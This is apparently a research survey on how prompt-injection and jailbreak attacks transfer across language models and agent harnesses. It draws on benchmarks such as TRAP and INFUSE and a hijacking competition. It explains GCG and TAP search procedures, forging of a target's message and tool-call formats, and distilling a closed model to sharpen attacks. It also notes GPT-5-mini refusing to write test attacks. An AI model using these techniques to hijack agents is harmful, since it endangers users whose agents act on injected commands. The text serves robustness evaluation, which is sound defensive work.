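The lopsidedness alone does not show whether a model is robust or only different, as *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* illustrates. TRAP gives six models the same 630 injections, made by combining 18 ordinary tasks on copies of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn with 35 persuasive texts. An injection succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link. Injections that had worked on GPT-5, the most robust of the six, transferred 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those from DeepSeek-R1. TRAP's developers conclude that the injections that succeed on the strongest model are approximately a subset of those that succeed on weaker ones.

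Because every model faces the same injections, transfer in the two directions has the same numerator. If S(A) is the set of injections that hijack model A, then

transfer from A to B = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| ÷ |S(A)|

transfer from B to A = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| ÷ |S(B)|

In total, 80 injections hijacked GPT-5, 273 hijacked DeepSeek-R1, and 71 hijacked both. Those 71 are 88.8% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 but 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The percentages differ only because the totals differ, and they would differ even if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. In that case, about 43% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 would also work on DeepSeek-R1, and about 13% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 would also work on GPT-5, matching each model's hijack rate across all injections.

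The size of the overlap is better evidence. The published percentages determine the counts in this table, and the chance column assumes unrelated weaknesses:

| Model compared with GPT-5 | Hijacked, out of 630 | Hijacked on both | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap if fully nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 16 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 24 | 80 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 171 | 65 | 22 | 80 |
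| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 35 | 80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 13 | 80 |

All five overlaps are much closer to full nesting than to chance, but some of this nesting may have little to do with the attacks' wording. Of the 80 injections that succeeded against GPT-5, 77 used a button and three used a link, and buttons also did much better against the other models. If half of the cases used buttons, this difference alone would raise the overlap with DeepSeek-R1 expected by chance from 35 to about 47. The tasks and the places where the injections appear could have similar effects. Some of the overlap exists because some situations are easy for any attacker.

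When few attacks succeed on a model but those that do transfer well, the model may be either robust or incompetent. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest attack success rate of the six models, 17%, but it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so it may not have been capable enough to carry out the injected instructions. The injections that did work on it succeeded on the other models about 70% of the time on average.

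In the competition, each model had its own set of attacks, so the numerators do not have to match, but part of the asymmetry must have the same cause, since almost any group of attacks will do better on Qwen3 VL than on Opus. Comparing attacks on the same target helps show whether those from Opus are stronger. The attacks that had broken Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time on both Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, while the average replayed attack succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini and 30% on Kimi. The attacks from Opus do seem to be stronger, as nesting predicts.

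They also transfer about as well as strict nesting would allow, given that they do not always work on Opus either. With only 44 attacks, the sampling error in each cell is about 15 percentage points either way, and it is larger if attacks on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

### Weak points that do not line up

An earlier competition found the same asymmetry. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on the more robust models transferred best. The researchers suggest using transferability as a rough measure of an attack's strength. In many of the attacks the user was the attacker, so the results do not concern hijacking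 alone.

Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same maker tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Differences in overall strength alone would not obviously produce this pattern. Related models may have similar thresholds, or training may give each family its own weak points. Hofer and colleagues saw a much stronger family effect with machine-optimised strings, which transferred mostly to other Qwen models.

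In the 2026 competition, attackers succeeded more often in ordinary tool use than in computer use across all models combined, but they succeeded more often in computer use on Opus (1.1%, against 0.6% in tool use) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Faked reasoning, which imitates the agent's own train of thought, worked relatively well on all the main groups of models, but it was no longer the most successful strategy when the organisers replayed attacks across models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this may be because models expect their reasoning in different formats. Forged formatting was among the best strategies against Claude and GPT models, but the open-weight models were more susceptible to other tricks. In TRAP, appeals to consistency or to what other people do worked most often on GPT-5, and appeals to authority worked most often on DeepSeek-R1.

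Nesting can even be reversed, because an attack that requires a lot of skill from the target model may fail on a weak model and work on a strong one. *The Trojan Example* (2025) presents a method for jailbreaking, not hijacking, that hides a forbidden request inside puzzles and templates. Prompts optimised on stronger models such as GPT-4o did badly on the small Llama3-8B, with a success rate of 17% in one case. Llama3-8B usually did not refuse, but it could not decode the puzzles and produced nonsense. Prompts optimised on Llama3-8B were simpler, and they succeeded 93% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents in the 2026 competition were probably all capable enough for this effect to matter little.

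A more serious doubt is that an attack's "source" may not be the model it was developed on. The numbers of successful attacks on several models rose steeply at certain points, and Dziemian and colleagues think that participants had found effective strategies and then reused them. There were also four groups of near-identical attacks that worked on several models, and a single participant wrote all the attacks in each group. If someone developed an attack on an easy model, tried it on all the others and found that it also worked on Opus, the matrix would count it as an Opus attack that "transfers" to the easy model. If this happened often, the 44–81% range overstates how well attacks developed on Opus alone would transfer. But it would not explain why attacks from Qwen3 VL fail on Opus.

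Nesting seems to explain most of the pattern for attacks that people write in ordinary language, with exceptions for particular families and settings. Even so, the failure of Qwen3 VL's attacks shows only that Opus's threshold lies above their strength, not how far above. The 12,000 attempts on Opus itself show that it is hard to hijack.

The same pattern makes a robust model useful for developing attacks. Dziemian writes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. This is an exaggeration for a single attack, since the transfer rate to some models was not much above 40%. But it is probably about right if the attacker has a few dozen different attacks that work on Opus.

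### The 95 attacks that Gray Swan published

Gray Swan released its scenarios, its judging system and 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL 235B but did not transfer to any closed model. It kept the other attacks private. The British and US institutes received the full data, and AI developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to train defences.

The 95 attacks are easy to reuse as a test set because they are public and come with everything needed to run them. If a researcher runs them on GPT-5 or Claude and sees no successes, the result mostly reflects how Gray Swan selected the attacks, so the 3/n bound does not apply. The attacks are more useful for testing a new defence around Qwen3 VL, where they are known to have worked, or for testing other open-weight models, which played no part in the selection.

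The published attacks also don't show how many of the replay set's 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL broke at least one closed model. Gray Swan's announcement says that the 95 published attacks failed to transfer, but it doesn't say that these were all the attacks that failed, and it calls the release a small sample. Even if all 95 came from that set, the remaining 181 may include others that failed.

Dziemian describes the 95 attacks as "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems". There is a good case for publishing them. Anyone can download Qwen3 VL and search for attacks on it, so the release gives a determined attacker little new. Commercial products often have filters that the competition left out, which should lower the risk further. Other researchers also need real examples to check the competition's methods.

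Still, the evidence for "safe" is thinner than it sounds, because each attack had only one run per target. Ten of the 15 targets were closed models. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each of them would fail on all ten with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

if the runs are independent. It would pass Gray Swan's test more often than not, and could then hijack about 50 of every 1,000 closed-model agents that read it. Some of the 95 may be like this. A handful of further runs on each closed model would have caught many of them, at little cost for so small a set.

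The test also covers only the competition's models and scenarios. An attacker can reword a published attack until it works on a closed model, or wait for a new model that is vulnerable to it. Someone skilled enough to reword an attack this way could probably write attacks without the 95, so the added danger is modest. "Unlikely to work unchanged on the closed models tested" would have been more accurate than "safe".

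The statement leaves out people who run open-weight models. All 95 attacks worked on Qwen3 VL at least once, and attacks from that model often succeeded on other vulnerable models too. A company with an email assistant built on Qwen3 VL now has to deal with 95 public attacks, and may not have the filters a commercial provider would add.

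## Why attacks carry over between models and what stops them

For Claude Opus 4.5, 12,000 direct attempts helped show whether the model was robust or only different, but many transfer tests lack such evidence. Much of the theory of transfer comes from research on image classifiers, and it explains why a transfer rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

### Vulnerability times similarity

Suppose an attacker wants to alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, so the attacker tries to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss points in the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest, and the gradient's length is how fast the loss rises in that direction.

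Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what happens when an attacker computes a change to a picture on one classifier (the source) and uses it on another (the target). Let s be the source's gradient, t the target's gradient, and d the change, whose size is at most e.

1. For a small change, the target's loss rises by about d · t, the dot product of the change and the target's gradient.
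2. The attacker does not know t, so the best available choice is to go as far as possible along the source's gradient: d = e × s ÷ |s|.
3. Putting this d into the first step gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ e × (s · t) ÷ |s| = e × |t| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length |t| reflects how vulnerable the target is, and the cosine reflects how similar the two models are. In a direct attack the source and the target are the same model, so the cosine is 1 and the rise is e × |t|. No attack of size e can do better under this approximation.

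A transfer test measures only the product, so a low score could come from either factor. Here are two invented targets, with e = 0.1:

| Target | Gradient length | Cosine with the source | Rise under transfer | Rise under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The transferred attack has the same small effect on A and B, but a direct attack has twenty times as much effect on A as on B. Trying more source models would help somewhat to distinguish the two, because a source that resembled A more closely would do more damage to A, while no source could raise B's loss by more than 0.05.

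A's cosine of 0.05 is about what chance would produce. The pictures of handwritten digits in these experiments have 784 pixels, and two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1 ÷ √784, or 0.04, positive or negative. An attacker can therefore learn almost nothing from such a source about where A is weak.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula by training source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 pictures of the digits 8 and 9. The higher the cosine between two models' gradients, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. Among models trained by the same algorithm, those with shorter gradients also resisted direct attacks better. This did not hold across algorithms, since a logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

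The source model also affects transfer in a way the formula leaves out. Complex classifiers have bumpy loss surfaces, so a search for an attack can end on a bump that other models lack. Even a classifier of the same kind may lack it if it was trained on different pictures. Attacks developed on simpler, smoother classifiers transferred better on average, so an attack may fail to transfer because the source was poorly chosen.

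For language models, the formula is only an analogy. An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, and an injection may add several sentences. Hijacking also requires the agent to take particular actions, and a higher loss does not guarantee them. People who write attacks by hand do not follow a gradient. Developers also train their models in different ways, so comparing gradient lengths between, say, Qwen and GPT-5 would mean little. Transfer should still depend on both vulnerability and similarity, and we cannot tell from a low transfer rate which one is low.

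### Why two models share weaknesses

An attack can work without following the gradient exactly. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many directions of change, all perpendicular to each other, would each fool a digit classifier. The squared cosines between the gradient and such a set of directions add up to at most 1. If each direction needs a cosine of at least c, there can be no more than 1 ÷ c² of them, which is 25 for c = 0.2.

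On one pair of simple networks, they found an average of 44 such directions on the source, and about 25 of them also fooled the target. The more directions an attacker can use, the more likely two models are to share some. But the overlap was much smaller on a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, where only about 2 of 15 directions carried over.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the lines that two networks draw to separate one digit from another. A picture had to move 1.64 units on average to cross the source network's line, and the second network's line was only 0.32 units from that one. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had been trained on attacks. The attacks in these tests had a size of 5, enough to go well past both lines. Similarly, in the hijacking competition, attacks strong enough to work on Opus usually worked on weaker models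 too.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the similar lines drawn by separately trained models to what they learn from the data. Some patterns in pictures predict the right label but are brittle, meaning that tiny changes can reverse them. The same attack will fool two classifiers that rely on the same brittle pattern. To test this, the researchers altered pictures to fool one network, ResNet-50, and relabelled them with the wrong answers. They then trained five other types of network on these pictures. Attacks on ResNet-50 transferred best to the types that learned most from the altered pictures, as measured on ordinary ones.

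If this account is right, models trained on much of the same web text would likely share weaknesses too. The account also suggests that a transferred attack can fail on a model that isn't robust, because that model relies on different brittle patterns.

Tramèr and colleagues built an example of this. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one quadratic, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels in the middle of every picture so that they had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, but the quadratic one came to depend on it. After retraining, both classifiers were still vulnerable to small changes, but to different ones. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic classifier, and ordinary gradient attacks fooled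 only the linear one.

So two models can learn the same task from the same data and both be easy to attack, yet attacks made on one can still fail on the other. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real data ever behave this way. Testers also cannot solve the problem by trying attacks from every possible source. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that finding all the regions where models' weaknesses overlap may be infeasible, because there are so many possible attacks and combinations of models.

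### Failed transfer with two different causes

Research on transfer between language models grew quickly after *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, a gradient-guided token search. The paper covers jailbreaks rather than hijacking. The researchers used GCG to find nonsense strings on small open-weight models such as Vicuna, then added the strings to harmful requests sent to closed models. Success rates varied widely among the closed models. The strings worked better on GPT models, and the researchers suggested that this might be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

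Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reproduced some of these results, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They mostly avoided drawing conclusions about closed models, because a developer might have quietly patched a model against the published strings or put a filter in front of it.

Transfer was inconsistent across the 13 open-weight models tested. Strings made with the 2023 method worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but did not increase harmful answers on Llama2-7B-Chat or on two other models trained with human or AI preference judgments. Strings developed on Llama2-7B-Chat failed even on Llama2-13B-Chat, a larger model from the same family.

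Direct attacks helped explain why transfer had failed. When Meade and colleagues ran GCG on Llama2-13B-Chat itself, for up to 24 hours per string, the strings raised the share of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, so the model was robust to GCG run for that long. Models that had only learned to imitate safe answers refused most harmful requests when asked plainly, but direct GCG attacks broke them faster and more often.

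Attacks also failed to transfer in another study, but for the opposite reason. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open-weight models that accept both pictures and text. They used gradients to create pictures that made a model answer harmful requests. This worked on every model they attacked directly, usually within 500 steps of the search, whether or not the model's language component had received safety training. But the pictures hardly ever worked on any other model. Even a picture optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none of the models outside the group.

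The researchers then looked for conditions under which the pictures would transfer, and found that the models had to be extremely similar:

| Relation of the target to the attacked model | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, some extra training data | Harmfulness score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 40%, against 30% with no attack |
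| Same starting point, training split into two stages | No transfer |
| Attacked together with seven other close relatives of the target | Close to the maximum for most targets |

The score on the attacked models was about 87.5%. In the second row, training the same model for longer on the same data removed most of the attack's effect. Direct attacks broke every model in the study, so these attacks failed to transfer because the models differed. A tester who had only the transferred picture might have wrongly concluded that the extra training made the model safer.

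Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that such models may be more robust to gradient-based transfer attacks than models that read only text. This is reasonable for attackers who have no model closely similar to the target to work on. They also stress that better transfer attacks may exist, and they produced one themselves when they had eight models similar enough to the target.

### Making the source more like the target

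If similarity drives transfer, making a source model more similar to a target should make attacks transfer better, even though the target stays the same. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, after comparing 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

They measured the similarity of two models by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and comparing the models' internal vectors for them. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors in each model. The more of these neighbours two models shared, the higher their similarity. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each.

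A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of whether it worked on a very similar model, but only sometimes a good predictor for a dissimilar one. This statistic measures whether the attacks that are stronger on one model are also stronger on the other, not what share of them transfer. Attacks can rank in the same order on a robust model and a weak one even if the robust model stops nearly all of them.

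The experiment used distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Angell and colleagues trained a source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would not lose the ability to refuse. This training involved no harmful requests to the target. In the largest of the three model pairs, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2 27B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target, and so did new GCG attacks developed on the distilled source.

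This supports the guess from 2023 about Vicuna and ChatGPT. It is also fairly direct evidence that some attacks fail to transfer because the models differ, since the target was exactly as robust after the experiment as before. However, the researchers counted only jailbreaks that were strong on the source model, and distillation can change which ones those are, so part of the improvement may come from a different selection of attacks.

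An attacker could use the same method against a closed model, because collecting harmless answers requires no access to its weights and looks like ordinary use. But distillation may not always help. Within one model family it hardly increased similarity, perhaps because the models were already about as similar as they could get.

Sharing a base model has a comparable effect. Companies often build products by fine-tuning an open-weight model (training it further on their own data). *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the base model's internal representations predict which jailbreaks will transfer to a fine-tuned version. For versions of Llama2-7b-chat, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more, even for a version left out of the predictor's training. An attacker who knows which base model a product uses could therefore pick out promising attacks before trying any on the product.

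All these studies concern jailbreaks, and hijacking may differ. A hijacked agent's harmful action may look ordinary, so the safety training that jailbreaks have to defeat may matter less. How models represent instructions and their sources should matter in both cases.

### When the format does not match

Different tokenizers can stop an attack from transferring, though they have little to do with how models respond to an instruction. GCG tunes an exact sequence of tokens, and a target with a different tokenizer may split the same characters differently, so it never receives that sequence. Meade and colleagues could not optimise one string for Llama2 and Gemma together because the two use different tokenizers. Attacks in ordinary language should suffer less from this, since a sentence keeps its meaning however the tokenizer divides it. Sharing a tokenizer does not guarantee transfer, as the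 two Llama2 models show.

The chat template can make a bigger difference. On AgentDojo, Chang and colleagues saw large gains when an injection used the target's own markers, and usually larger ones when it also imitated the format in which the model calls tools:

| Target | Plain text | Own message format | Own message and tool-call format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 47.4% |
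| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 69.4% |

Under plain-text attacks, GLM-4.5 appears almost 60 times as resistant as Qwen3-235B. When the attacks use each model's own formats, it is only about twice as resistant. Some of GLM-4.5's resistance is therefore real, but most of the apparent gap came from using a weak attack. Matching a model's format more fully does not always make an attack stronger, since the tool-call version was slightly less effective against GPT-oss-120b.

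Forging a model's message format helps attacks less on some models than on others. On InjecAgent, imitating Grok-2's format raised the success rate only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues think this is because Grok-2's template separates roles only weakly, so forged markers have little influence on the model. If so, a test that used only forged markers would not show that plain text works on Grok-2 almost as well.

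Testers who know a target model's format can rewrite an attack to fit it before running it, but the exact format of a closed model is usually secret. Chang and colleagues still had some success against closed models using formats borrowed from other models. They found that closer formats work better, but they could check this only on open-weight models, and they estimated closeness using smaller models from the same families.

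### The same model in another harness

The clearest evidence that attacks can fail for reasons outside the model comes from an experiment in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) that kept the model the same. The paper's benchmark for agents that work through the command line has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up software, and 56 attacks hidden in places like files and terminal output. Most of the testing used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which the model issues one shell command per turn.

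The researchers then took cases in which an attack had succeeded and reran them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI. These give the model a set of structured tools instead of a bare command line. The model, the task and the attack stayed the same. Only 102 of 456 attacks, or 22.4%, succeeded again:

| Model | New harness | Cases | Attack succeeded again | User's task completed |
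|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Code | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Code | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Codex CLI | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Codex CLI | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

The total counts 90 of GPT-4o-mini's cases twice, once in each new harness. On those 90, the two harnesses gave similar results, 22.2% in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex CLI.

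The model's weights stayed the same, so they cannot explain the drop, but the change of harness may not explain all of it either. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often the attacks succeed when rerun in the original harness, so some of the first successes may have been luck. Others may never have been hijackings. GPT-4o-mini judged which agents had been hijacked, and when people checked a sample of runs, they agreed with 71% of its positive verdicts. The sample contained unusually many disputed cases, so the judge is probably more accurate than that overall, but some of the 456 recorded successes may still be errors. If 60% of them would have succeeded again in an exact rerun (an invented figure), the new harnesses still stopped nearly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

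The models' inability to do their tasks explains less of the failure to transfer than the table might suggest. GPT-4o-mini completed very few tasks in the new harnesses, whereas it completed 62.6% under attack in the old one. But excluding it raises the attacks' overall success rate only to 25% (54 of 216). GPT-5.4 completed over half of its tasks in Codex CLI, yet 84% of the attacks on it failed.

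It seems unlikely that attacks failed in the new harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, mainly because the harnesses blocked the harmful action. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this separately, but they did add two kinds of restriction to Mini-SWE-Agent that blocked commands the user's task did not call for. Across five models, neither produced a clear drop in the attack success rate, and in one case the rate rose. The scoring helps explain this, because the judge counts an agent as hijacked if it tries to follow the injected instruction, even when the attempt fails. The same rule applied to the reruns in the new harnesses, so blocking an action would not by itself have turned a success into a failure. Restrictions could still matter indirectly, for example if the model uses a different tool to read a file and never sees the hidden text.

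Another possibility is that the new harnesses give the model better instructions. In Mini-SWE-Agent, telling five models to follow only the user's request, and repeating this after every command, reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. If Claude Code or Codex CLI contains similar warnings, part of the drop comes from a real defence that would also work against some new attacks. The service through which the researchers reached the models does not explain the drop, since changing it alone shifted the success rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

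The results therefore don't show whether the new harnesses are safer or only different. The researchers reran only attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, so they could not have found an attack that fails there but works in Claude Code. Finding such attacks would require developing them in Claude Code.

The result means that tests on commercial products can overstate a model's robustness. When an attack developed on an open-weight model in a research harness is tried on a closed product, both the model and the harness change. Suppose half of such attacks would still work after the change of model alone, and 22% after the change of harness alone. If the two effects are independent, only 11% would work after both changes, and the model would get credit for failures caused mostly by the harness.

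### Agents that obey but do not finish

As with *WASP*, the result can also depend on whether a test counts attacks that the agent starts but does not finish. In *INFUSE*, a judge looks for signs that the injection changed what the agent did, and a program looks for concrete traces of the attack, such as an altered password file. The program found no trace in about 39% of the runs that the judge counted as hijacked. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 cases in which the two disagreed and found that the trace was most often missing because the agent had started on the attacker's goal but not completed it.

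The choice of score can reverse a comparison between a weak model and a strong one:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Hijacked, according to the judge | Hijacked, according to traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |

Llama-3.2-3B looks safer than GPT-5 if only completed attacks count, but slightly less safe if attempts count too. For a company deciding what to deploy today, completed attacks may be what matters, since a model that cannot finish an attack does less harm. But that protection disappears once the model gets better at completing tasks. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary part of the work, carried it out, and then completed the user's task.

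A test's limits, like a model's incompetence, can make the model look robust. The judge's score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2%, the lowest of all 19 models, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because many of the model's runs hit a spending limit and stopped early.

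## What attackers can find with the weights, with queries, or with neither

In a pure transfer test, the attacker develops the attack without access to the target model. Real attackers can usually do more, because anyone with an account can query most closed models. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence of robustness if an attacker would have found a working attack after a few hours of queries.

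### Levels of access

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a target. The attacker in a transfer test has none of them, which adds a fourth row to this table:

| Access | What the attacker gets from the target | Typical search |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal states and gradients | Let gradients suggest changes to the injection |
| Output probabilities | Text, and how likely each possible token was | Try changes and keep those that make the wanted answer likelier |
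| Text only | The model's answers | Have another language model rewrite the injection after each failure |
| No contact | Nothing | Develop the injection on another model and replay it |

Vendors decide whether outsiders can see a model's token probabilities. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that some services returned a probability for every token, OpenAI returned the 20 most likely, and others returned none. Some vendors had begun returning fewer probabilities, which blocked a class of attacks.

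An attacker who can query the model cannot necessarily query the victim's agent. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a realistic attacker cannot see whether the victim's own task succeeded, and so has to develop attacks elsewhere beforehand. The attacker can practise on a similar agent built on the same model, but the attack still has to transfer from that agent's harness to the victim's. When Nguyen and colleagues changed only the harness, 22.4% of successful attacks worked again. Success rates from direct attacks on a benchmark therefore probably overstate how often an attacker who does not know the victim's harness would succeed.

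Each level of access includes everything in the rows below it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats robustness to white-box attackers as implying robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. The implication holds for the best possible attack at each level, but a particular white-box method can do worse than a particular black-box one, and with text it often does.

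### How GCG and TAP search

In the version that Hofer and colleagues ran, GCG adjusts the 30 tokens around the attacker's goal as follows:

1. Choose a sentence that a hijacked agent might say, such as "I will delete all files in the directory".
2. Compute the loss, which is −log P(that sentence, given everything the agent has read).
3. Use the gradient to find token swaps that should lower the loss, test 256 of them, and keep the best.
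4. Repeat for 800 steps.

That makes about 205,000 candidates for one injection. In a test on office tasks, the attack succeeded in about 14% of runs when the tokens were split around the goal, compared with 8% when all 30 came before it and 3% when they all came after it.

Chen and colleagues attribute GCG's modest results to aiming it at what the agent says, such as an announcement that it will delete the files, when a hijacking needs the right tool call with the right arguments. But Hofer and colleagues had even less success when they aimed GCG at the exact tool call.

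TAP uses three language models. An attacker model writes candidate injections using a list of strategies, such as faking authority. The target agent reads each one, and an evaluator model scores from 1 to 10 how far the agent's first response goes along with the attacker's goal. Partial scores let TAP improve candidates before any attack has worked. In each round, TAP keeps the best eight candidates, and the attacker model writes three variations of each after reading the agent's answer and tool calls. A search runs for at most five rounds and covers roughly 100 candidates. It took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on a high-end GPU.

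### Direct and transferred attacks on GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four workplaces, making 80 task pairs. They ran each search four times per pair and tried each resulting injection six times, for 1,920 runs per method and target. For the universal versions, they searched for wording that worked across 18 training pairs from every workplace except Travel.

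On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of runs with tailored injections and 24.1% with universal ones. TAP succeeded in 44.6% and 45.2%, respectively, without using the weights. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded in only 4.5% and 4.7%.

Outsiders cannot run GCG on a closed model, so the researchers replayed the injections from Qwen3-4B. On GPT-5 they succeeded in under 1% of runs across the 80 pairs. The full results of their closer transfer test, on the 20 pairs picked for success on the source, were:

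| Target | Tailored GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

An evaluator with only this table would conclude that GPT-5 stops over 98% of injections, including ones that hijack a far larger Qwen model about a quarter of the time. The table doesn't show that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are equally safe, because the attack succeeds too rarely on all three to rank them.

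Against GPT-5, universal TAP broke 24 of the 80 pairs (30%) at least once, while tailored TAP broke about 14%. Their success rates per run were nearly the same, so the tailored injections must have been more reliable on the pairs they broke. If one success in 24 runs counts as breaking a pair, tailored injections succeeded in about a third of runs on the pairs they broke, and universal ones in about a sixth. An attacker who knows the victim's task would therefore want tailored injections.

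An attacker who can query the model would also face limits. GPT-5's universal injections never worked on the Travel tasks, so an attacker who did not know what kind of agent they were targeting might fail entirely. The same method hijacked Qwen3-4B in 45% of runs but GPT-5 in under 5%. GPT-5 is the more robust of the two, though less robust than the transfer test alone would suggest.

### Two changes at once

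It is tempting to read the gap between under 1% and 4.7% as the value of query access. But the researchers changed the search method along with the access:

| Method | Developed on Qwen3-4B, replayed on GPT-5 | Developed on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Under 1% | Impossible without the weights |
| TAP | Not reported | 4.5–4.7% |

The most useful missing experiment is to replay on GPT-5 the injections TAP found on Qwen3-4B. They might well fail too, since GPT-5 tends to ignore the blunt commands that work on Qwen3-4B. But TAP was nearly twice as successful as GCG even on Qwen3-4B, so some of the difference between their results on GPT-5 could come from the method.

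The transfer results also come from only one source model, which has four billion parameters. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that optimising injections on several models together might make them transfer better. Using a larger source model, or one more like GPT-5, might have the same effect.

The result of the direct attack depended heavily on which model wrote the injections:

| Target and version of TAP | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
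|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tailored | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, tailored | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

An evaluator who used universal TAP with GPT-5-mini would have measured a success rate of 0.4% by direct attack and under 1% by transfer. The two results would have seemed to confirm each other, but both tests were weak.

GPT-5-mini often refused to write attacks, which was part of the trouble. At first, about 47% of its outcomes were empty or contained a refusal, and some of its injections included a warning to the target that they were malicious. Rewording the instructions cut the share to about 23%. TAP's evaluator model was also unreliable. Only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it judged successful had actually worked, and a false success could end a search early. A better evaluator might have raised the 4.7%.

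### Gradients add little for text

Hofer and colleagues also ran GCG with candidate token swaps chosen at random instead of by gradient. On the Slack and office tasks, the random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and the standard one in about 25%. The random version succeeded at least once on about 67% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for the standard one.

The random version still used the loss to choose among its candidates. The search benefited from knowing how likely the wanted sentence was, which an attacker can sometimes learn from output probabilities without the weights. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and they recommend searching over text directly.

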